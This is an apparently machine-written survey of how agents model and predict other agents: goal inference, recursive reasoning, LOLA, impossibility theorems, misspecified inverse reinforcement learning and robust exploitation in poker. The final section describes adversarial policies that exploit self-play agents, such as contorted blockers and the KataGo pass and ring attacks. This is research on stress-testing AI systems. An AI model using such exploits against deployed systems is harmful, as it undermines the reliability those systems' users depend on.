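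Suppose the walk has a utility of −1 for Harold and staying at home has a utility of 0. If he thinks there is a 0.9 probability that the library is open and the book is worth 2 to him, the expected utility of going is 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8. If he thinks the probability is 0.1 and the book is worth 18, it is 0.1 × 18 − 1 = 0.8. Both versions of Harold therefore go with the same probability, whatever the value of β. The observer cannot learn from his trip which version is right, so the posterior depends on the prior. Most people would expect the library to be open at noon on a Tuesday, but at midnight on a Saturday the Harold who badly wants the book becomes more plausible. If he is carrying a book that is due back tomorrow, he may know that the library is closed and only want to use the returns box.

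A different choice can separate the two explanations. Suppose Harold passes a shop where he would be certain to get the book at a total cost of 5. Buying it is worth 13 to the desperate Harold and −3 to the other Harold, so if he walks past the shop, he probably isn't desperate. But an observer has to wait for such a choice, and some goals can't be told apart however long the observer watches.

The merging car can sometimes create such a choice itself. A driver who keeps her speed may want to go first, or she may be happy to let the car in but not have noticed it. If the car indicates clearly, she may slow down if she hadn't noticed it, but she won't if she wants to go first.

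### Reasoning about each other's reasoning

The driver on the main road is also predicting what the merging car will do. Her action may depend on that prediction, which may depend on what she thinks the car predicts she will do. Recursive reasoning means modelling these beliefs to one or more levels.

A guessing game illustrates level-k reasoning. Everyone in a large group names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Level-0 players guess at random, so their average is 50. A level-1 player assumes everyone else is at level 0 and guesses two-thirds of 50, about 33. A level-2 player assumes everyone else is at level 1 and guesses about 22. Each further level multiplies the guess by two-thirds, so the guesses approach 0, which is the equilibrium.

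Reasoning more deeply doesn't necessarily help. If everyone else is at level 1, the winning number is 22. A level-1 player misses it by 11. A level-3 player, who guesses 15, misses by 7, and someone who plays the equilibrium misses by 22. A player does best by reasoning exactly one level deeper than the others, and so has to know how deeply they reason.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, developed the interactive POMDP for interactions that last several steps. An agent in an ordinary POMDP assigns probabilities to the possible states of its physical surroundings. The interactive version adds a model of the other agent to each state. That model can be as simple as a running tally of the other agent's actions, or it can include the other agent's own beliefs and payoffs. Those beliefs can include a model of the first agent.

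They illustrate this with a game in which one door hides a prize worth 10 and another hides a tiger, which carries a penalty of 100. An agent can open a door, or take a penalty of 1 to listen for a growl, which correctly indicates the tiger's side 85% of the time. If the agent considers only its next move, opening a door is better than listening once it is more than 90% sure where the tiger is. One growl isn't enough, but two from the same side raise the probability to 97%, which makes opening the other door worth +6.7 on average.

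Now suppose a second agent is playing at the same doors, and the tiger is randomly placed again whenever either agent opens one. If the second agent opened a door between the two growls, the first growl no longer helps locate the tiger. The first agent is then only 85% sure where the tiger is, and opening a door has an expected value of −6.5. It may hear a door creak, but creaks are only 90% reliable, so it also needs to predict what the other agent did.

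An ordinary POMDP can only treat the other agent as noise, such as a constant 0.2 probability that it opens a door on any turn. An interactive POMDP can model the agent as likely to listen again after hearing one growl, and likely to open a door after hearing two from the same side.

Infinitely nested beliefs are not computable, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi use a finite number of levels. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about its physical surroundings and treats the other agent as noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 models of the other agent, a level-2 agent has beliefs about level-1 models, and so on.

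The computation required grows with each level because every model of the other agent is itself a planning problem. If an agent considers up to M models at each level, it has to solve on the order of Mˡ POMDPs at level l. With 10 models, it has to solve about 10 POMDPs at level 1, 100 at level 2 and 100,000 at level 5. Even a single POMDP can be very hard to solve.

The computation also grows with each turn, because the agent has to consider everything the other agent might have observed and how each observation would have changed the other agent's beliefs. In the tiger game there are six possible observations per turn, from two growls and three creak signals (left, right or silence), so five turns produce 6⁵ = 7,776 possible histories. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) reduces this computation by following a random sample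 of the possible beliefs at each level, but the agent still has to compare just as many possible plans. Another method does address planning, but according to *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013), the size of the beliefs it handles grows exponentially with how far ahead the other agent plans.

An agent that reasons to a fixed level can fail to predict an opponent that reasons more deeply. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi explain that adding levels cannot fully remove this limit, because an optimal agent would have to model the other agent's model of itself, which leads to the kind of self-reference found in Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

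A merging car that assumes too little depth of reasoning treats the other driver as having a fixed probability of yielding, so it may wait indefinitely for someone who would have braked as soon as it began to move over. Assuming too much depth is more dangerous. The car may predict that the driver expects it to merge and will therefore brake. If she is reading a road sign and isn't thinking about the car, it merges into her path.

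### Modelling how the other agent learns

The other agent's policy can also change through learning. If cars of one make always wait, drivers who meet them every day may learn that they needn't make room. A good model of these drivers today would still leave out how the cars' policy changes the drivers' behaviour by next month.

Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA, includes this effect. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, start from a "naive learner", which repeatedly adjusts its policy in whatever direction most increases its own payoff while treating the other agent's policy as fixed. That direction is the gradient of its payoff. A LOLA agent predicts that the other agent is about to take one such step and maximises the payoff it will get afterwards. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the two policies, V₁ and V₂ for the payoffs, and ∇₁ and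 ∇₂ for gradients with respect to each policy. Agent 1 then changes its policy by

δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂,

where δ and η are step sizes. The first term is the naive learner's step. In the LOLA term, ∇₂V₁ is how much agent 1 gains or loses as agent 2's policy changes, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ is how agent 1's policy alters the direction in which agent 2 learns.

An example shows what the extra term does. Suppose a favour lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the receiver's by 3. Agent 2 does agent 1 a favour in a fraction x of rounds, and agent 1 returns a fraction r of those favours. Then V₁ = 3x − rx and V₂ = 3rx − x. If agent 1 treats x as fixed, returning favours only lowers V₁, so it reduces r towards zero. Once r is below 1/3, doing favours lowers V₂, so agent 2 learns to stop, and both payoffs fall to zero.

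The LOLA term here is η × (3 − r) × 3. Agent 1 gains 3 − r for each unit increase in x, and raising r by one unit adds 3 to the rate at which agent 2 learns to do favours. With η = 0.5, the term is always at least 3, while the loss from raising r is at most 1. Agent 1 therefore raises r until it returns every favour, agent 2 learns to do a favour every round, and both agents get 2 a round.

This works only if agent 2 is learning. If its x stays at 0.5, agent 1 loses 0.5 a round and gains nothing in return.

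Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player loses 1 a round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other player loses 3. Pairs of naive learners mostly learned to defect and averaged −1.98 a round, while pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06. LOLA agents played tit-for-tat (cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move) with a probability of 81%, compared with 20.8% for naive learners.

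Those LOLA agents had direct access to each other's exact policies, which real agents rarely have. In a harder game, two players collect red and blue coins, and each is assigned a colour and loses points when the other takes a coin of that colour. LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time when they had access to the other's policy, and about 60% when they had to infer it from the other's actions. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour.

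The experiments also included a "second-order" agent, which assumes that its opponent uses LOLA. The table gives each agent's average payoff per round in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

| Agent | Against a naive learner | Against a LOLA agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |
| Second-order LOLA | −1.46 | −1.17 |

The second-order agent does worse than ordinary LOLA against both a naive learner and a LOLA agent. It assumes one level too many for the naive learner, but its assumption about the LOLA agent is correct, so being exactly one level ahead didn't help, unlike in the guessing game. These results come from one small game with one step size, and other games could give a different order.

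Two LOLA agents also model each other incorrectly, since each assumes the other is a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other's learning without having to adapt in return. As a result, LOLA can push both agents away from a stable outcome where they would otherwise have stayed.

*Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traces the failure to agents that press ahead and count on the other to respond, like two drivers who each speed up because they expect the other to brake. Its remedy uses a term that adjusts an agent's policy to the step it expects the other to take. Foerster and colleagues had left this term out of their original rule.

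## Theory: what behaviour cannot reveal

A better learning method might correct the errors that two LOLA agents make about each other, but some errors remain whatever method the agents use. In certain games, two rational players cannot both learn to predict each other. Even an observer who predicts a person's behaviour perfectly may be unable to tell what she wants.

### A grain of truth

In 1993, Kalai and Lehrer studied whether two players can learn to predict each other in a game repeated forever. Both players update a prior over each other's strategies by Bayes' rule and always play a best response. Kalai and Lehrer said a prior has a "grain of truth" if it gives some weight, however small, to the strategy the other player is really using. If both priors meet this condition, then with probability one the players learn to predict each other, and their play approaches an equilibrium.

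A small grain is enough because it limits how many bad forecasts a player can make. Each forecast averages over the strategies in the prior, so if the true strategy has weight w, the forecasts give any sequence of actions at least w times the probability that the true strategy gives it. Bad forecasts tend to lower the first probability relative to the second, so they can't continue indefinitely. In a game with two actions, the squared differences between forecast and true probability add up, on average, to at most ln(1/w)/2 over the whole infinite game. With w = 1/1,000, this limit is about 3.5, so the forecast is wrong by more than 0.1 in at most about 345 rounds on average, though those rounds may come late in the game.

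It is hard to ensure that each player's prior contains a grain of truth. The other player's true strategy is a best response to its own beliefs, so each prior has to include best responses to the kind of beliefs the other player holds. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example where this works. Two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma consider only strategies of the form "cooperate until round t or until the other defects, then defect forever". The best response to any prior over these strategies has the same form, so each prior contains the other player's true strategy. If the players add tit-for-tat to the list, the best response is no longer on it.

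From 1997 onwards, Nachbar argued that for some games, such as matching pennies, it is hard to find any plausible prior that meets the condition. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and A wins if the coins match while B wins if they differ. Suppose each believes that the other shows heads with some fixed but unknown probability, and at first treats all values as equally likely. After B has shown six heads and four tails, A's forecast for heads is 7/12, or 0.58. Heads now gives A a slightly better chance of winning than tails, so A shows heads for certain. Later, once the tally favours tails, A shows tails for certain. A's strategy therefore has no fixed probability of heads, so B's prior, which contains only strategies with a fixed probability, excludes it.

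### How one forecast undermines the other

Nachbar's argument leaves open whether players could do better with a different prior, or without priors at all. Foster and Young (2001) proved in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* that in some games, rational players cannot learn to predict each other's behaviour, whatever learning rule they use.

In their example, two players of matching pennies compete for treats. If both show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, a milk shake. If A shows heads and B shows tails, A buys B a coke, and if A shows tails and B shows heads, a bag of chips. Neither knows how much the other likes each treat. B has alternated between tails and heads for ten rounds, ending on heads, so A predicts tails and decides to show tails. But if B is also a good predictor, she foresees that A will act on this prediction and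 shows heads, which makes the prediction wrong.

If both players choose an action for certain, one of them would do better by switching. Both can therefore predict well only if at least one is choosing at random and the other knows the probabilities. But a rational player chooses at random only when both actions are worth exactly the same to her. If B thinks A will show heads with probability 0.127, this requires

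0.127 × u(buy cone) + 0.873 × u(eat chips) = 0.127 × u(drink coke) + 0.873 × u(buy shake),

where u is how much B values each outcome. If B's tastes can take any value in a continuous range, the probability that they satisfy this equation exactly is zero. After ten rounds there are only finitely many possible histories, and so only finitely many forecasts B could have made, which means the probability is still zero when all of them are considered. In every round, then, at least one player is forecasting badly. The economist James Jordan used this kind of argument in 1993 for players who care only about the current round.

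Foster and Young extended it to players who plan ahead. They assume a two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium uses every action. Each payoff changes by a small random amount before play begins, and each player sees only their own payoffs. Both players are perfectly rational and learn only from the actions they observe. Then, with probability one, at least one player's average squared forecast error does not go to zero, and play does not come close to equilibrium.

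The proof starts by supposing that both players learn. Nearly all their forecasts must then be right over some long stretch. Each can secure an average payoff of about zero by tossing a coin, and since one player's gain is almost exactly the other's loss, neither can correctly expect much more. If one player strongly favoured an action, the other would predict it and gain more than that. So both must randomise throughout the stretch, which requires each to be exactly indifferent between, for example, showing only heads and showing only tails. The difference in value between these two plans rises steadily as one part of the payoffs rises and the rest stay fixed. At most one level of that part makes the difference zero, and the probability of drawing exactly that level at random is zero.

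The theorem covers games in which a player does worse by being predictable, such as the one between a fare dodger and a ticket inspector. The merging car is in a different position because its prediction and the other driver's support each other. If she expects the car to merge, she yields, and if the car predicts that she will yield, it merges. Foster and Young also have a weaker result that applies to any finite game. If the random additions to the payoffs follow a normal distribution, prediction fails with positive probability, because a large enough addition can turn any game into one like matching pennies.

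The result also depends on strict rationality. A perfectly rational player switches completely from heads to tails if the expected payoff for tails becomes even a billionth of a cent higher. Under Boltzmann rationality, a small change in a forecast changes the response only slightly, so there is always a pair of forecasts that remain correct after both players respond to them. This does not guarantee that the players would find that pair.

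### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues answered Nachbar's objection by constructing a very large class of strategies that includes the best responses to beliefs over the class itself. Circularity makes such a class hard to construct. If two programs try to predict each other by running each other, neither ever finishes. And if a program could look up a prediction of its own output, it could do the opposite and make the prediction wrong.

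Their solution gives every program access to a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?", even about programs that consult the oracle themselves. It must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller, but it may answer at random if the two are equal. Suppose a program uses the oracle to find out which of its two possible outputs, 0 or 1, is more probable, and always gives the other one. Any definite answer would be false. But if the oracle gives each answer with equal probability, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5, and either answer is allowed. Similarly, in matching pennies, the oracle's random answers provide the exact mix of heads and tails that an indifferent player has no reason of her own to choose.

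The resulting class contains every strategy that an ordinary program can compute, and the best responses. A suitable prior over it therefore has a grain of truth, so Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that the prior has a grain of truth even when the opponents are Bayesian agents of equal power. If the players must also learn the rules of the game, best responses may not lead to equilibrium, because an agent may keep avoiding an action that it wrongly believes to be disastrous, just as the merging car keeps waiting when its estimate is too low. Leike and colleagues prove that play still approaches equilibrium if every agent uses Thompson sampling, in which the agent repeatedly draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true.

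This is consistent with Foster and Young's result. A prior can give positive weight to no more strategies than there are programs, and no program can exactly compute more than a negligible share of the numbers in a continuous range. Opponents whose payoffs can't be computed exactly fall outside the class. Real software, however, has payoffs of limited precision. If each of B's four payoffs were a 32-bit number, there would be 2¹²⁸ possible versions of B. If A's prior gave equal weight to the right strategy for each version, A's total squared error would average at most about 44, so on average at most about 4,400 rounds could have an error above 0.1. A would still need a prior that includes the right strategies.

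No computer can run a reflective oracle. A program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the oracle's answers, but it can't determine when they have settled. More recent work has extended the result without removing this limit. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) also constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses a related oracle for agents that are part of the world they predict. These proofs show that mutually consistent beliefs exist, but they don't give a practical way to find them.

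### One policy, many goals

Inferring goals is difficult even when behaviour never changes. In the last section, a shop on the way to the library could help distinguish between two explanations of Harold's trip. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who knows a person's whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation, so no further choice can reveal anything new. The observer still has to split this policy into a reward function and a "planner", the procedure, biases included, that turns the reward function into actions.

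Take a driver who always eases off for merging cars. Her policy fits all of these explanations:

- She wants to let cars in, and she plans perfectly.
- She wants to keep cars out, and she plans perfectly badly, always choosing the worst action for her goal.
- She has no preference, and eases off out of habit.

Every reward function fits every policy, because for any reward there is a planner that produces that policy. A perfectly bad planner with the reward reversed behaves like a perfectly good planner with the original reward, because the two reversals cancel out. Similarly, for a single choice, reversing the signs of both β and the reward leaves the Boltzmann probabilities unchanged. In the earlier example, a driver who wants to let the car in eases off with probability 0.73 at β = 1, and so does a driver who wants to go first at β = −1. Observers normally assume that β is positive, but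 the behaviour itself doesn't support that assumption.

All these explanations make the same predictions, so the choice between them matters only to someone who wants to help the driver or judge her. Suppose an assistant has to choose a lane for her. One lane is worth 1 to her and the other −1, but the assistant has no idea which is which. If it chooses wrongly, she loses 2. Tossing a coin gives an expected loss of 1, and no other way of choosing guarantees a smaller one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result of this kind: for any policy an assistant follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

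We can't tell a person's goals from their exact opposites by choosing the simplest explanation of their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward together. Running the planner on the reward gives the policy, so adding a few instructions to any such program turns it into a description of the policy. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. "She eases off whatever the reward" adds almost nothing to that description, so it is one of the simplest explanations available. Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds very little length, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original.

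The true explanation is probably longer, because a realistic planner would have to include many details. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for things, and the effect is apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is informal, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since anyone could invent one in which the true explanation is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that considering running time as well as length doesn't solve the problem.

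The obvious objection is that people infer each other's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. One such assumption might be that people rarely do the exact opposite of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few assumptions like this will be enough to infer the rest from data.

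Looking at how an agent reaches its decisions may also help. In their example, Alice plays poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob bets confidently, and she calls. One program for Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 0.5, because she wants the money. Another estimates it from Bob's confidence and calls if it is below 0.5, because she wants to flatter him by letting him win. Both programs call here, but the difference is visible in the code, provided that the variables represent what their names suggest.

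### Which errors about people matter

Assuming a particular kind of planner makes inference possible, but the assumption will never be exactly right. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) works out which errors are harmless when the observer has unlimited data. The first two rows of the table are for an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality. The discount factor in the third row is the number by which an agent multiplies a payoff for each step of delay.

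| What the observer gets wrong | What the inferred reward still gets right |
|---|---|
| The value of β | The ranking of all policies from best to worst |
| The pattern of mistakes, if the best action is always the likeliest | The best policy |
| The discount factor | No guarantee, even for the best policy |
| How actions lead to outcomes | No guarantee, even for the best policy |

If the observer instead assumes that people never make mistakes, there is no guarantee under any error in the model.

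The first row and the earlier finding that overestimating β makes inferred rewards worse seem to conflict because they involve different data and different lists of candidates. If the driver eases off 73% of the time and the observer assumes β = 5, the observer infers that easing off is worth 0.2 more to her instead of 1. This understates her preference but gets its direction right. An observer who sees her ease off once, and has a fixed list of goals with fixed payoffs, can't rescale the payoffs and becomes overconfident.

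In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee nearly correct results, contrary to what they had expected in 2023. They measure error on a scale from 0, where two reward functions rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite ways. The error can reach about 0.5 however small the mistake in the discount factor, and the same holds for mistakes about how actions lead to outcomes.

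Suppose, for example, that a woman can borrow $1,000 now and repay $1,010 in a year, and her discount factor is 0.99 a year. The loan is worth 1,000 − 0.99 × 1,010 = $0.10 to her. With payoffs in dollars and β = 1, she takes it with probability 0.525. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.98 calculates that the loan should be worth $10.20 to her. To explain her weak interest, the observer mistakenly infers that she dislikes borrowing by an amount worth $10.10. For a loan of $1 million on the same terms, the same 0.01 error in the discount factor would lead the observer to infer a dislike worth $10,100.

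Small errors in the observed behaviour can have a larger effect, and any finite sample contains some. A driver who eases off 50.1% of the time slightly prefers to let cars in, but an observer who estimates 49.9% will infer the opposite preference. Skalse and Abate prove that under any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, including Boltzmann rationality, tiny errors can bring the distance close to 1. This is a strict standard, because the driver's preference is so slight that getting it wrong does her very little harm. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a different measure might allow weaker guarantees.

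Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also start with a negative result but reach a more optimistic conclusion. Suppose an observer records how hard a driver brakes, on a continuous scale. Her true policy might differ from the assumed one only in extremely narrow bands around the recorded values. The two policies would be almost identical overall, but the inferred reward can be very far from the true one because the observer fits it to exactly those values. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the differences would have to coincide with the actions that the observer happened to record.

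They then prove that, under one condition, the damage is limited:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average difference between the true and assumed policies.

The difference between policies here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they are identical. The condition, called strong log-concavity, is that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards at a rate of at least c as the reward's parameters change. Informally, this means a person who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. If c = 0.5 and the policies differ by 0.01, the average squared error is at most 0.04, and halving the difference halves this limit. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that breaks the condition, but in their experiments with simulated biases and human data, small errors in the model did not produce large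 errors in the reward.

Skalse and Abate object that the condition is opaque and that Hong and colleagues' measure of error is misleading. Under that measure, doubling every reward counts as a large error even though it leaves a person's preferences unchanged, while two tiny rewards with opposite signs count as nearly the same even though they imply opposite preferences.

The condition also explains much of the disagreement. It requires every change in the reward's parameters to affect behaviour, but some changes don't. For example, if someone has an annual discount factor of 0.99, adding $990 to a payoff now and subtracting $1,000 from the one that always follows a year later won't change what they do. Skalse and Abate's proofs about the discount factor use changes like this, and Hong and colleagues' condition excludes them. A reward function with a few weights, perhaps for speed and following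 distance, may satisfy the condition, but a large neural network that can assign any reward to any situation almost certainly won't.

### Familiar and unfamiliar situations

These problems often don't matter for predicting what someone will do in a familiar situation. The observer who is wrong about both the borrower's discount factor and her dislike of borrowing still gives the correct probability, 0.525, that she will take the one-year loan, because the two errors cancel. A tally of her past decisions would predict this just as well. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that under the standard models several reward functions fit the same behaviour, but that this ambiguity does no harm as long as the observer uses the inferred reward in the environment it came from. This is not guaranteed in a new environment.

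But researchers infer a reward instead of copying the policy because they may need to use the reward in a new environment, as Hong and colleagues explain. Suppose the borrower is now offered a loan of $1,000, with $1,020 to be repaid after two years. The loan is worth $0.30 to her, so she takes it with probability 0.57. The observer calculates that it is worth $10.29 to her, even after subtracting the imaginary dislike of borrowing, and predicts that she will take it with probability 0.99997.

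Seeing her decisions about both loans does not necessarily correct the mistake. An observer who allows a separate dislike for each kind of loan can still explain the decisions with a discount factor of 0.98, by setting the dislikes at $10.10 and $20.09, and will be wrong again about a three-year loan. If the observer instead assumes that she dislikes every loan equally, no single value fits with a discount factor of 0.98, while 0.99 fits with no dislike at all. This assumption corrects the mistake only if she does feel the same way about every loan.

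## Theory and simulation: acting on a model that may be wrong

An observer with a wrong model of a borrower loses nothing until it acts on the model, for example by lending her money. The loss then depends on how heavily the decision relies on the prediction. In a competitive game, an opponent can exploit a player's reliance on a wrong model. A robot on a road or in a crowd has no opponent, but a wrong model can still make it move or stop at the wrong time.

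### The risk in a best response

Suppose a player of rock, paper, scissors thinks the opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If the player is right, the best response is to play paper every round, which wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 points a round. If the opponent switches to playing only scissors, the same strategy loses a point every round.

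Exploitability measures this risk. It is a player's average payoff in equilibrium minus the average payoff of the player's actual strategy against the opponent that hurts it most. The equilibrium payoff here is 0, so always playing paper has an exploitability of 1. The equilibrium strategy, which plays each move a third of the time, has an exploitability of 0.

The opponent may even have deliberately misled the player into adopting the wrong model. In rock-paper-scissors, it can play extra rock until the player starts to favour paper, and then switch to scissors. Playing extra rock doesn't lower the opponent's average payoff while the player sticks to the equilibrium strategy, because every move then earns the same on average.

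A player who is unsure of the model can rely on it in part, and some ways of doing so are better than others.

| Strategy | Gain per round if the model is right | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Paper in one round out of three, the first strategy in the rest | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| Paper two-thirds of the time, rock one-third | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

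Mixing paper with rock gains twice as much as the strategy above for the same risk, because rock beats scissors, the move an opponent would use against paper.

### Restricted Nash response

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, found a way to compute such strategies in large games. The player assumes that the opponent must follow the model with probability p and can otherwise do anything, then solves this modified game for its equilibrium. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes the modification as a chance move at the start of the game that only the opponent sees. The player's strategy in the equilibrium is called the restricted Nash response.

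In the example, the restricted response is the ordinary equilibrium strategy if p is below 2/3, the mixture of paper and rock if p is between 2/3 and 8/9, and always paper if p is higher. At p = 0.75, if the opponent uses its freedom to do as much harm as possible, the mixture still yields 0.75 × 0.167 − 0.25 × 0.333 = 0.042 a round, while always playing paper yields −0.063.

Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy earns more against the model than the restricted response without also being more exploitable. A strategy that did would also earn more in the modified game, so the restricted response would not be a best response there.

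They tested the method on two-player limit Texas hold'em, measuring winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. On this scale, a player who folds every hand loses 750. To model each of seven poker programs, they typically recorded five million hands and counted how often the program folded, called or raised in each kind of situation. Where they had no observations, they assumed the program would call. For each model, they then computed a best response and a restricted response, with p set to keep the restricted response's exploitability near 100.

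The table covers two of the seven programs. PsOpti4 was an early success at near-equilibrium play, and A60 was a failed experiment with large weaknesses. The averages in the last column come from the individual results against the six other programs and a near-equilibrium program. The near-equilibrium program's own average counts play against its own copy as 0.

| Target | Strategy | Winnings against the target | Average against the others |
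|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | Best response | 137 | −167 |
| PsOpti4 | Restricted response | 85 | 37 |
| PsOpti4 | Near-equilibrium | 36 | 59 |
| A60 | Best response | 2,170 | −472 |
| A60 | Restricted response | 582 | 7 |
| A60 | Near-equilibrium | 93 | 51 |

The best response to A60 won 23 times as much from A60 as the near-equilibrium program did, but against other opponents it lost nearly two-thirds as much as it would have by folding every hand.

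The restricted responses also did worse than near-equilibrium play against opponents they were not designed for, so they are worth using only if the target turns up often enough. If the other opponents turn up equally often, the target must appear at least 31% of the time for PsOpti4 and 8% for A60. The full best response does better than the restricted one only when the target appears more than about 80% of the time for PsOpti4 and about 23% for A60.

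Johanson and colleagues also built a program that switched between four restricted responses according to how well each was doing. It won more than the near-equilibrium program against two competition programs that nobody had modelled. A version that switched between best responses did poorly against both. The researchers could calculate exploitability only in a simplified version of poker with about 6 billion states. The full game has nearly 10¹⁸ states, so its worst case may be different.

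### Playing with the opponent's money

A restricted response still loses to its worst-case opponent. Safe exploitation rules out such losses. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) defines it as play that has an expected payoff of at least the equilibrium payoff, whatever the opponent does. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) applies this condition to a whole match instead of to each round, so a player can risk what it has already gained from the opponent's mistakes.

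In ordinary rock, paper, scissors, the player can never safely leave the equilibrium strategy. That strategy earns an average of exactly 0 against every opponent, so the player never has a surplus to risk. Suppose, though, that a player who fails to show a move in time loses 1, and the opponent misses a turn. The player now has a surplus of 1. If its model is right, playing paper for one round has an expected gain of 0.25, while playing the mixture of paper and rock for three rounds has an expected total gain of 0.5. In the worst case, either choice only uses up the surplus. Lucky wins do not add to the surplus, because only the average effect of the opponent's mistakes counts.

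Nobody can compute the exact equilibrium of a game as large as no-limit hold'em. For such games, Jeary and Turrini replace the equilibrium payoff with the worst-case payoff of the player's own approximate strategy, which gives a weaker guarantee.

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, make safety independent of the opponent model. Their program plays Leduc hold'em, a small form of poker. It counts the opponent's actions and puts a confidence interval around each frequency. It treats a habit as exploitable only if the whole interval lies more than ten percentage points from the equilibrium frequency, and then assumes the smallest deviation in the interval. It computes restricted responses at several values of p. Before playing one, it calculates exactly how much the worst possible opponent could win against that strategy, and discards the strategy if the amount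 exceeds a budget. A wrong model can therefore reduce the program's winnings, but it cannot push the expected loss per hand over the budget.

Against one opponent with many small weaknesses, a restricted response with p = 0.5 achieved 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of its exploitability. Li and Huang also tried playing the best response in a fixed share of hands, like the second strategy in the rock, paper, scissors table. With the same estimates of the opponent, this strategy's exploitability was 2.04 chips a hand, nearly 14 times the budget.

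The calculation is exact only in games small enough for a computer to search completely. The program also needs time to gather evidence. In a larger version of Leduc hold'em, short matches often ended before it could confirm that the opponent had any weakness.

### Opponents unlike the training partner

Many strong game-playing programs have no separate model of their opponent. They learn by self-play, playing against copies of themselves. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) explain in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that such a program predicts its opponent's moves from its own policy. Its implicit opponent model is that the other player plays as it does, which is true in training but can be false against anyone else.

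Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, tested such programs in games between simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner, trained by self-play, lost 47% of games to an ordinary blocker. The researchers then froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it, with less than 3% as much training as the runner had received. The new blocker won 86% of games while lying on the ground in contorted positions, without ever standing up.

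The trained blocker's posture triggered bad actions in the runner. Unfamiliarity alone does not explain the runner's losses, since a blocker that lay limp won less than 1% of games. When Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's information about the blocker's position with a fixed reading, the runner won 99% of games against the trained blocker. Against the ordinary blocker, the same change raised the runner's losses from 47% to 78%.

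The attack was less effective in simulated sumo, where a wrestler who falls over loses at once. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. It won 88% of bouts against one opponent but only 62% and 45% against two others, less often than ordinary wrestlers did.

These robots were not especially good at their games, so a stronger program might have resisted such an attack. Wang and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for Go, a game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo's network predicts the opponent's next move, but only as an aid to training. The attacking program, by contrast, had an explicit model of its opponent, because it could run KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

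The first attacker made KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search ahead. Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games. They then trained another attacker against the repaired program. This one got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring.

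| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games the ring attack won |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

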